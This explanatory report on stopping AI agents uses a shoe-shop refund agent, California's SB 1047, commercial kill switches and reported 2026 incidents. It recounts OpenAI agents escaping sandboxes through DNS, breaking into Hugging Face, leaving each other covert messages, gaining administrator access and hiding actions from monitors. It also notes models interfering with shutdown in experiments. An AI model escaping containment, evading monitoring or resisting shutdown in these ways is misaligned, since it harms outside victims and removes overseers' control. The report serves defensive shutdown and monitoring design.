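A manager with one switch only has to decide whether to use it, but if there are six, the manager also has to work out which one fits the problem, often at night and with poor information. Knight's staff had no written procedure for choosing, so they improvised while the system was still trading.

The September incident at OpenAI suggests that a simple rule isn't enough. Monitoring detected the agent's outside contact after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard reports that this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped, and that staff halted it by hand about two and a half hours after the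 reviewer acknowledged the alert. The 30-minute rule, which seems to have covered runs of this kind, was about a month old.

A single stop path is also a single point of failure. The shop should have a second way to carry out the same full shutdown, which gives staff a backup without another choice to make. For example, they could revoke all the agent's credentials if the program doesn't respond to the main switch.

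People's reluctance to press a switch that closes the shop's main service channel remains the harder problem. A reasonable compromise is to write a list of the few situations in which staff should use a narrow stop, and to make full shutdown the default for everything else. If the manager doesn't recognise a fault as one on the list, they can then press the main switch without having to diagnose it.

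### California's attempt to require it

In 2024 California came close to making the ability to shut down a legal duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to very expensive AI models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as ending the operation of all of the following:

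- the training of a covered model
- any covered model that the developer controls
- all derivatives of a covered model that the developer controls, including unmodified copies, copies with a limited amount of further training, and copies combined with other software.

If the shoe shop's agent used a covered model on the provider's servers, a full shutdown would have taken the model away from the shop and every other customer. The definition did not include copies downloaded and run independently, because the developer no longer controlled them.

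Training and use don't always need the same stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the abilities to restrict training, inference (running a trained model) and later modification as separate. It argues that measures aimed at training become less relevant if a dangerous model already exists. SB 1047 put training and operation under one definition, which would help a developer that didn't yet know which stage was causing the problem. The paper also concludes that governments must develop the means of halting AI before they need them. The bill applied the same principle to companies by setting its deadline before training began.

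The bill also required the developer to write a safety protocol describing in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer could choose the conditions but had to follow the protocol. It had to publish a copy, which it could redact for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets, and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request. Knight had made no similar decision in advance about when to disconnect. A developer could still have chosen conditions so extreme that they would almost never arise.

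During a full shutdown, the bill required the developer to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would seriously damage the state's security, economy, health or safety. This provision mentioned shutting down particular derivatives as well as the model itself, so a developer might have kept one version running for a power company, for example. Keeping it running could prevent serious harm, but people would have to weigh the consequences in the middle of an emergency, which the ISO standard for machines is meant to avoid. Developers would have needed to find out beforehand which customers depended on the model and what they would do without it.

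The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model, according to a June 2024 analysis for the California Assembly. The operators could then have stopped the training if the developer couldn't or wouldn't.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their use. It would have exempted small models in high-risk settings while heavily regulating large ones doing harmless work. This objection to the bill's scope also applied to its shutdown duty, since a small model controlling hospital equipment would have needed no shutdown capability.

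One reply is that a developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, when nobody yet knows all the ways customers will use it. Barnett and colleagues rate limits on computing power as ready to use, but think that thresholds based on a model's capabilities still need significant work. The bill also aimed at extreme harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage, and it let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027. These are fair answers if the aim is to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful models, but they don't help with the everyday failures of smaller systems, for which Newsom's objection seems right.

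The bill's clause on critical infrastructure also loosely addressed the danger that a shutdown would itself cause harm. Software companies that build on downloadable models might have feared losing them, but the definition covered only what the original developer controlled. The bill did less to address the possibility that hackers could take over a shutdown mechanism, a concern that The Indian Express reports in the renewed debate of 2026. It required cybersecurity protections for the model but not for the shutdown mechanism.

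California's next bill, SB 53, was less demanding. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident, but not to maintain that ability. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). The federal Kill Switch Act would go further than either bill by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

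### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

OpenAI stopped the training run after the agent reached the chatbot through DNS. It later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Staff had caught only one agent, but the company treated the weakness as one that could affect all of these models.

The pause therefore covered a broad range of models, but OpenAI defined it by one function, the use of tools. A model that can only return text cannot send a request through DNS. The wording doesn't make it entirely clear whether "with tool-use" also limits the training and evaluation, or only the inference. Customers probably noticed little. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes these research settings from those in which customers use released models, and the company later described what it restarted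 as "internal inference".

OpenAI also said at the outset that before ending the pause it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It decided not to resume training the model involved, although the training process already penalised this kind of behaviour.

The company soon had more reason to think that stopping a single run would not have been enough. Mediafax reports that a review found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and that the monitoring had rated some of them less severely than it should have. In some cases, an agent was judged to have failed to get out because it hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, even though its requests had left the isolated environment.

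OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is the time between the incident on 20 September and the restart, but the wider pause began after the incident, so it must have been shorter.

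During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured OpenAI services. Some of these let agents escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the problems before restarting, and it now bars internet access during the training of its most advanced models. Fixing only the DNS gap would have left the other escape routes open. OpenAI could have searched for them without pausing, but its most capable models would have kept training in the same insecure environments during the search.

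Anthropic had similarly paused some of its AI work that summer after incidents of its own, then resumed most of it under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Stopping first and restoring later works only if someone can reliably judge whether the restored parts are sound. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told both organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

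## Can the fault be found in time to stop only part of the system?

A narrow stop works only if someone identifies the faulty part of the system before the damage is done. The choice between a narrow stop and a full one therefore often depends on how long it takes to find the fault and what the system does in the meantime.

Suppose the shoe shop's agent pays out £8,000 in false refunds between four o'clock on Friday afternoon and eight on Monday morning, or £125 an hour. Shutting the agent down costs about £150 an hour in lost sales. If the manager doesn't know where the fault is, leaving the agent on while someone looks is slightly cheaper. If false refunds were £600 an hour, shutting the agent down first would be much cheaper, however short the search. Like the shop's earlier sums, this comparison only works for losses the shop can recover, and the manager also has to know how fast they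 are growing.

### From the fault to the switch

The table lists five places where the shop's fault could be, with the smallest stop that would end the harm from each.

| Where the fault is | What has happened at the shop | Narrowest stop that suffices | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool connection | The refund tool reads pence as pounds | Disconnect that tool | Send the tool a test request by hand, without the model |
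| Instructions given to the model | Tuesday's update told the model to trust any photograph | Restore Monday's instructions and end the conversations that began under Tuesday's | Try the same message under both sets of instructions |
| Shared memory | A fraudster has planted a false note that every conversation reads | Disconnect the memory until someone has cleaned it | Repeat the request with an empty memory |
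| A stolen credential | A thief sends refund requests straight to the payment company | Revoke the credential | Look for payments that are missing from the program's own log |
| The model itself | The model believes any customer who insists firmly enough | Withdraw the model from every function that calls it | Try the same message in another function, then on a different model |

Staff should check for a stolen credential first, because they only have to compare two lists and because a thief can use the credential without the agent. If the manager shuts down the whole agent but leaves the credential valid, the false refunds will continue. Revoking just the credential would stop them.

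A fault in the model is the hardest to confine, because the shop's three functions all use one model with different instructions and tools. The model computes its replies about refunds and lost parcels from the same internal numbers. If those numbers make it too ready to accept a confident customer's claims, every function has the weakness, but staff may notice it only in refunds, where it costs money.

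Instructions and memory also reach the model as text, so a fault in either can look like a fault in the model. Staff can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time on a copy of the agent that has no access to real accounts. They need to repeat each test because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If a fault appears in one run out of twenty, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time. The shop would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A computer can do those runs quickly, but only if someone has already prepared the test messages.

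These checks work best when there is only one fault. If an attacker has planted a false note and also stolen a credential, staff may find the note, clean the memory and believe they have finished, without noticing the stolen credential.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Several kinds of fault occurred together when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI described what its staff noticed and halted in a technical report in August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review for METR and Redwood Research published the same day, focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's response was outside its scope, and the reviewers did not check the company's report, so the account of who noticed what inside OpenAI is the company's own.

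The victim's account of the attack is in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a later technical timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What people noticed | What they halted |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no halt |
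| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym test | Nothing: on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's responders find that an intruder has had administrator control of an internal software server | OpenAI takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials, then resumes the tests on 7 July |
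| 9–13 July | Hugging Face detects an intrusion into its production systems | Hugging Face cuts off network access and revokes the affected credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model is behind it | |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym completely and initially denies all research workloads outbound network access |
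| 23–29 July | OpenAI finds one more copy of a model from the family involved | OpenAI shuts down the model family, stops all training and use of the main model, and then shuts down the extra copy |

By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced the alert to one test and seen that the agents were using a message board. They knew enough to stop only that run, two weeks before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Stopping the run might not have prevented the break-in, because agents had been using message boards in training since May. But the run continued that day because OpenAI decided to let it, although staff had already found where the activity came from.

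On 5 July OpenAI applied a narrow stop, but it addressed only part of the fault. Responders took a compromised server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response did not yet recognise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had seen it eight days earlier. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. Agents reached the internet again less than two days later, because OpenAI had repaired the tool without changing the model's tendency to look for ways round its limits.

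The source of the attack on Hugging Face then stayed unknown for eleven days, from the first recorded action on 9 July until 20 July. Hugging Face could see the attacker's actions but not the model producing them, while OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know whom they had attacked. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the companies made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in OpenAI's internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

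Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to a model running on their own computers, and say they then finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. An operator that plans to use AI to find a fault should therefore check beforehand that the model will process the evidence.

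Hugging Face was able to act without first identifying the source. The last recorded action in the intrusion, on 13 July, came after its security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A victim can often block access to its own systems without knowing who the intruder is. This protects only that victim, though, and the agents' activity inside OpenAI resumed or continued until at least 19 July.

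OpenAI likewise acted on partial knowledge that day, stopping the ExploitGym runs before anyone there had linked them to Hugging Face. But the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, and one created an administrator account. Three minutes before the stops began, an agent solved the challenge it had been given.

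Stopping the main model alone would have left some of the activity running. Greenblatt's summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), attributes roughly 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face attack to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July, agents using yet another internal model picked up material earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access to the software server. OpenAI eventually used most of the stops in the table of faults: it disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages, revoked credentials, removed the software server from the research environment and withdrew the models. Ten days after the alert, it found a remaining copy of one model.

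Wijk and colleagues found an earlier fall in activity, when many agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July. They could not establish why, so this fall should not be counted as a successful stop.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring examines a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it about its own monitoring and after learning what to look for. The alert of 27 June had already given staff two weeks' warning, and another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. This is presumably why OpenAI now also expects teams to pause activity they cannot quickly explain.

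OpenAI ran these tests with many safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do, so the comparison with products that customers use is limited. The harm also appeared in another company's systems, far from the function that caused it. Google could find the fault more easily when Gemini drew inaccurate pictures of historical figures, because the pictures were the harm and only one feature produced them.

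### Warnings several steps ahead

A monitor that detects trouble before harm occurs would leave more time to decide how much of the system to stop. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents one for harm that develops through steps that are each reasonable on their own. In its example, an agent has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent reads customers' emails, saves the material in a file and emails the result with the customers' raw data included. A check that looked at each step separately might approve all of them.

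The monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only rise, since an agent cannot unread a password. Twelve rules convert the three records into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Reading sensitive data and then sending something irreversibly over a network counts as a violation.

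Dhodapkar and Pishori used recorded runs to estimate how often an agent moves from each level to another at its next step. They modelled these moves as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Raising the matrix of one-step probabilities to the power h gives the probabilities for h steps. An agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of committing a violation at its next step and a 46% chance of doing so within five. The monitor uses a separate matrix for each type of task and intervenes when the probability of a violation passes a chosen threshold. It can block the action, warn the agent, suggest a safer alternative or pause for human approval.

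The experiment used 40 simulated office and technical tasks and an agent running on Claude Sonnet. Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs, built the monitor from 285 and tested it on the other 72. The monitor detected 36 of the 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A second language model that judged each step separately detected only 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms.

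These results look less impressive when separated by type of task. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. Across these 357 runs, a rule that raised an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling task, without watching the agent, would have caught 97% of the violations and raised false alarms in 12% of the safe runs. On its test runs, the monitor caught 95% of violations and had the same 12% false alarm rate. The monitor may still have been useful for timing the intervention, but the experiment gives little evidence that it can separate dangerous runs from safe ones within the same type of task.

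The definition of a violation is also crude. The monitor detects that an agent has sent an email after reading sensitive data, but doesn't check the email's contents, so some recorded violations may be emails from which the agent had correctly removed the private details. The test runs probably included tasks that were also used to build the monitor, because each task had about nine runs and the split did not keep runs of the same task together. A check with a second model, Claude Haiku, showed similar patterns but included only 19 runs.

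Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran unsupervised for ever. This follows largely from the design, in which risk accumulates and a violation is permanent. Real agents usually finish their task and stop.

For the shop, such a monitor could pause a single conversation before the agent emailed a customer's address to a stranger. This very narrow stop would not require a diagnosis. The monitor predicts that a violation is likely but not what type it will be, so it could not identify whether the memory, the instructions or the model was the cause. An agent may take 3.7 steps in a few seconds, so the program would have to pause the conversation automatically and leave the diagnosis to a person.

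What an agent writes may be falsely reassuring. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" for a different failure, in which a model refuses a malicious request in text but later starts carrying it out. Several models did this in the paper's experiments, often beginning by inspecting files. If the shop's monitor closed a warning as soon as the agent wrote a refusal, it would miss any later steps the agent took to carry out the request.

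### Would narrower permissions do more good?

A sceptic might object that a stop always comes too late, and that operators should focus on limiting what an agent can do. The Hugging Face incident strongly supports this objection. Once the agents could run commands on one of the company's machines, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access across several of its clusters. Few organisations could notice an intrusion, find its source and agree on a narrow stop in that time, especially at a weekend.

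Permissions also limit the shop's losses before anyone notices a fault. If the payment company refuses to pay more than £500 a day in refunds requested by the agent, the shop can lose at most £2,000 from Friday to Monday, instead of the £8,000 it would lose without the cap. OpenAI's report supports the general principle of least privilege, giving each program only the access it needs. After the July outage, OpenAI removed a credential that many of its agents had shared.

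But permissions fail too. OpenAI meant to keep its test agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got round both restrictions. The company concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and called for several independent controls over prevention, detection and mitigation.

Permissions also can't prevent every harm that an agent does within its assigned job. A refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, so if customers send forged photographs to support £40 claims, each payment is within the agent's limits. Someone still has to notice the pattern and switch off refunds. A limit low enough to prevent this would leave the agent with little to do.

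An intermediate option is to check individual actions before they take effect. OpenAI offers an automatic review for its coding agent. A second model examines actions that need special permission and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs examined. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software that customers' agents use. Both results suggest that such measures can reduce much of the danger before anyone has to shut anything down, though nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed either one.

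Many harms build up gradually, so a stop does not always come too late. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so stopping its router even halfway through the incident would have saved the firm a great deal of money. Hugging Face could not make the four private code repositories that the agents downloaded secret again, but it could block the agents from further access. A stop is much more likely to come too late when the harm is done in a single irreversible step, such as emailing a customer's address to someone who is looking for her. To prevent that, the shop needs permissions that keep the address from the agent or a check before the email goes out.

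Narrow permissions can also make it easier to stop only the faulty part. If the shop uses separate credentials for refunds, order lookups and the overnight copy of the agent, the manager can check the payment company's records to see which credential the false requests are using, then revoke it and leave the others working. If all of them share one credential, staff have to trace the requests while the money is still going out.

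## What keeps running after a stop

If the shoe shop's manager shuts down the whole agent at five o'clock, a refund could still leave the account at ten past. The payment company may be processing requests it accepted before five, or a forgotten copy of the program may be running on another server. A full shutdown stops only what the shop controls and doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Switching off one function has the same limits, so the choice between the two depends partly on what each would leave running.

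### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where an agentic system can be stopped and finds that a halt at any one of them leaves part of the system running. The list isn't exhaustive, and it isn't in shutdown order.

| Stop site | What a halt achieves | What survives it | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no new output | Instructions it has already issued | The provider |
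| The interfaces to tools and services | The program can't use that tool | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route | The operator |
| The program's server | The program stops there | The model, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere | The operator or its cloud company |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program, with its tool requests under way | The provider |
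| The processors | Nobody can compute on them | Chips already sold, since export controls restrict buying them, not running them | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment goes off | Everything the agent has changed elsewhere | The electricity company or data centre |

To the shop, halting the model looks much the same as halting the model's servers, because the program gets no new instructions either way. The difference matters more to the provider, which can refuse only the shop's requests or take down servers that other customers also use. If the shop's engineers have set the program to call a second provider's model whenever the first doesn't answer, a sensible precaution against outages, the agent may be paying refunds again within seconds.

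Operators usually carry out a function-level stop by closing a tool connection. This works best when the agent has few other routes to the same result, so it suits the shop's agent, with its short list of tools, better than one that can run code.

Shutting down the program's server, which is probably what most people picture as a full shutdown, can leave the program running. Cloud services often restart a failed program automatically, and the overnight copy may be on a different server. If it is, the manager has closed the chat to every daytime customer, but the false refunds will start again at night unless someone also revokes the credential.

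The shop rents its server, so it can't shut off the processors or the power itself. Shutting them off isn't simple for anyone else either. Axios notes that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, and that companies are therefore combining several defences, including ways to shut down the resources that a rogue agent needs. According to Perez, cutting the power may also corrupt or destroy the logs that investigators need to work out what happened.

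The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that the six stop sites leave out the channel agents use to communicate. OpenAI's agents had left each other messages in a shared store of software components that OpenAI meant them only to read. If such a channel stays open after a stop, new agents can pick up what the stopped ones left there, as happened inside OpenAI on 19 July.

None of these sites lets anyone undo what an agent has already changed elsewhere. Perez calls this the blind spot of stop, which includes messages sent, payments made, orders placed and records altered, even in the operator's own database.

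### Shutting down in order

Operators have to shut down chemical plants in sequence because an abrupt halt can release the heat, pressure and reactive materials that a running plant keeps under control. Trained staff therefore follow written procedures. Perez sees a similar problem with AI agents. A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of these in turn.

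Suppose that at five on Friday the shop's agent has 40 chats open. It has approved 12 refunds that are waiting in the shop's own queue, and the payment company has accepted another 5 but not yet paid them. Thirty more have gone out since lunch. A full shutdown could then go as follows:

1. Block new tasks. Staff close the chat window to new customers and turn off the timer that starts the overnight copy at ten. This takes seconds and keeps the unfinished work from growing.
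2. Withdraw the credentials. Staff revoke the agent's access to refunds, vouchers and the order database. They need separate credentials for themselves, or they will be unable to do the rest of the work.
3. Cancel queued jobs. The 12 refunds in the shop's queue can't go through without the credential, but the program may keep them and pay them all when someone restores access on Monday. The 5 at the payment company no longer depend on the credential, so staff have to ask that company to cancel them.
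4. Stop helper agents. The shop's agent may have passed customers' photographs to a second agent for checking. If that agent runs on another firm's server with its own credential, it will carry on after the main program stops.
5. Halt the program. Staff turn off automatic restart, then stop every copy they can find.
6. Save the logs. Someone copies them to a place the agent could never write to, before anyone deletes the server or restores last week's version.
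7. Confirm from outside that nothing acts. Staff watch the payment company's records and the list of connections to the order database. They keep watching for longer than the longest-lived token and the longest delay between retries.
8. Find and repair completed actions. Staff go through the 30 refunds paid since lunch, along with the messages that customers received about them.

Most of this order is meant to prevent specific problems. If staff halt the program while its credentials are still valid, an automatic restart brings back a working agent. If they empty the queue while the chat is still open, the queue fills up again. If they halt the main program before tracing its helpers, they may lose the easiest record of which helpers it started.

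Saving the logs can wait until the sixth step only if the program writes each action to a separate store as it happens. Anything held only in the program's working memory disappears when the program halts. The law rarely requires operators to preserve this evidence. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only one partial requirement, in China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services. Under those rules, a provider that limits or stops such a service because of a major security threat must store the relevant records.

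The full sequence takes at least several minutes, which the shop may not have. If the shop is losing money quickly or a thief has the credential, staff should revoke the credential first, even though this will leave some orders half finished. Two people can do the first two steps at the same time.

If staff switched off only refunds, they would still have to do most of the clearing up, including cancelling the 17 unpaid refunds, checking for other copies and examining the 30 payments that had gone out. The shop would face less disruption because the 40 chats, most of which may have nothing to do with refunds, could stay open.

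### When the money has already gone

A stop can prevent only what hasn't happened yet. The payment company may still be able to cancel the 5 refunds it has accepted, but it has already paid the other 30. Getting that money back from customers' accounts takes a new transaction. The shop may have no right to charge a customer's card without consent, in which case it has to start by emailing the customer to ask for the money.

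Staff also have to decide separately whether to reverse each payment. If 22 of the 30 refunds were false, reversing all of them would take money from eight customers whose shoes did arrive damaged. A stop can be less selective, because customers whose genuine refunds it delays can still get the money on Monday.

Perez describes a worse case, in which an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Unwinding the completed trades is slow and costly, and it doesn't restore everything. Other actions, such as sending an email that gives away a customer's address, can't be reversed.

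If a stop interrupts a refund, the program's log may show that it sent a request while the order database shows nothing. Staff should check both against the payment company's records, which show whether any money moved. If every refund has a unique reference and the payment company rejects duplicates, staff can resend a refund they are unsure about under the same reference without paying the customer twice.

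Operators can reduce the number of reversals by adding a delay. If the payment company held each of the agent's refunds for two hours, staff could cancel everything from the two hours before a stop. With false refunds running at £600 an hour, the company would avoid having to recover £1,200 from fraudsters. Honest customers would wait two hours longer, which seems reasonable for a refund, though the same delay would be unacceptable for something like an emergency alert.

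### Cutting the network and the link to the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

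The NCSC wants organisations always to be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency thinks this may require more than stopping the AI process. It recommends controls that can quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs the model.

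Cutting the network keeps an agent from reaching the payment company, the order database or anyone else's systems. It also cuts off any copies in the same environment that staff have forgotten. The cut has to cover every route out, including DNS. Cutting only the link to the model stops the program from getting new decisions, but an agent that can write code may have already started a script that runs without the model. That script could keep sending requests until someone stops it or cuts the network.

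When the model is on a provider's servers, cutting the network may disconnect the program from both the model and outside systems, because it reaches both over the network. But at the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the agent has no external access and uses a locally hosted model. There is no outside connection to cut, so staff need a separate way to break the link between the program and the model.

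Staff also need a management connection that the agent can't use. If they manage the server and collect its logs through the connection they are about to cut, they won't be able to finish the shutdown.

Several of the NCSC's other recommendations would make a stop faster or more reliable. Turner lists a separate identity for each agent, credentials that expire as soon as practical, and proxies that add a credential to a request without revealing it to the agent. With such a proxy, the shop could withdraw the refund credential in one place, and no agent would have a copy to reuse. The agency also advises blocking all network connections except those the agent needs, which leaves staff fewer routes to check. It suggests that organisations make logs impossible to alter where they can, so that investigators can trust them.

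Outsiders should be able to tell whose agent is contacting them, according to the NCSC advice in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. This helps when the victim notices the problem before the operator does. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face separately spent days investigating the same attack, and a label on the agents' traffic might have shown Hugging Face whom to call. But the agents had left their test environment by routes OpenAI hadn't planned, so their traffic might not have carried the label.

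As Perez recounts, some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. Cutting a connection from outside the agent's environment meets that condition.

The NCSC's advice is mainly for organisations that build the environments in which agents run. If the shop rents its program from a software firm, it can't cut the link between that firm's servers and the model provider, and has to reach someone at the firm who can, possibly outside working hours. In a separate statement about recent incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on detection alone after the event "will not be enough". The shop should therefore agree with the firm beforehand on how to request a stop and how quickly the firm will carry it out.

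### What one commercial kill switch could stop

On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike launched AI Kill Switch. According to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*, it was available immediately to customers of Falcon Guardian, the company's system for monitoring agents inside an organisation. MuleSoft and JetStream already sold an off switch for agents, so CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, was exaggerating when he said that companies building agents had "never had the off button, and now they do". TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists other such products, including one from Straiker that can revoke an agent's access to particular tools and data.

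According to CrowdStrike, the switch stops the running agent, blocks it from starting again, and cuts off its access to the company's network. An authorised administrator has to trigger it, and the system records every action.

At launch, the product did less than "off button" suggests. CrowdStrike said it would stop agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is presumably a checkpoint that agents' traffic passes through, and an endpoint is a computer on which the customer has installed CrowdStrike's monitoring software. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also describes stopping agents on the endpoint as planned next. In the same announcement, CrowdStrike promises to terminate an agent "where it runs", but a checkpoint can block an agent's requests without ending a program on another machine. The launch version therefore seems to have been closer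 to closing the interfaces than to halting the program.

The block on restarting applies only to the computers that the administrator selects, so a copy on any other server could still start. Losing access to the company's network would have little effect on an agent that a software firm runs in its own cloud. CrowdStrike's announcement mentions no way to cancel requests that other companies have accepted, or to reverse payments. The shop's staff would have to do both themselves. The announcement also includes no test results.

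In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, questioned the focus on enforcement. He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. CrowdStrike's record of each action would help with the proof, but an administrator who picks the wrong agent will leave the harmful one running.

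Axios quotes OpenAI's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait for a person. Ten days after Axios published this, the training run that OpenAI expected to stop automatically continued until staff stopped it by hand.

### Copies on other people's computers

An operator can stop only the copies it can reach. If a former contractor kept a copy of the shop's program and a valid credential for the payment account, the shop could revoke the credential but couldn't stop that copy. The contractor could keep running it with other accounts, and the shop might never find out.

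Providers have this problem too when their models can be downloaded. A provider can remove the files from its website, but anyone who already has them can keep using the model without connecting to the provider. A shop that runs a downloaded model on its own computers controls the program, the model and both servers, so it can shut down its own agent more completely than a shop that rents a model. It is harder to stop a harmful copy run by somebody else who doesn't want to stop it.

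Other companies can then act only on the systems they control. The payment company can refuse the requests, and a cloud company can close the account if the copy is on its servers. Perez compares this with the Conficker worm, a program that spread itself between computers from November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names had to work together to contain it. One participant later recalled that the group could not compel its members, who would have left if it had tried.

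### Chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers want to put a stop in the processor, where it would also affect copies that nobody else can reach. Perez cites two proposals. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposes "operating licenses" for AI chips. A security module would let the chip work only while it had a valid licence key, which someone would have to renew periodically. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a version that uses firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. The chip would need occasional authorisation from its manufacturer or a regulator.

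Perez points out that this reverses the usual default, in which an agent runs until someone stops it. A licensed chip stops unless someone renews its licence. If thieves stole a powerful model and ran it in a secret data centre, the authorities could stop it by refusing to renew the chips' licences and waiting for them to expire, without having to break into the servers or win the operators' cooperation. The same method could disable smuggled chips, provided the authorities knew which ones were missing.

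The lock has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who has physical access to it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each chip. Each block would check the licence cryptographically, and an attacker who disabled a few would still have to defeat the rest.

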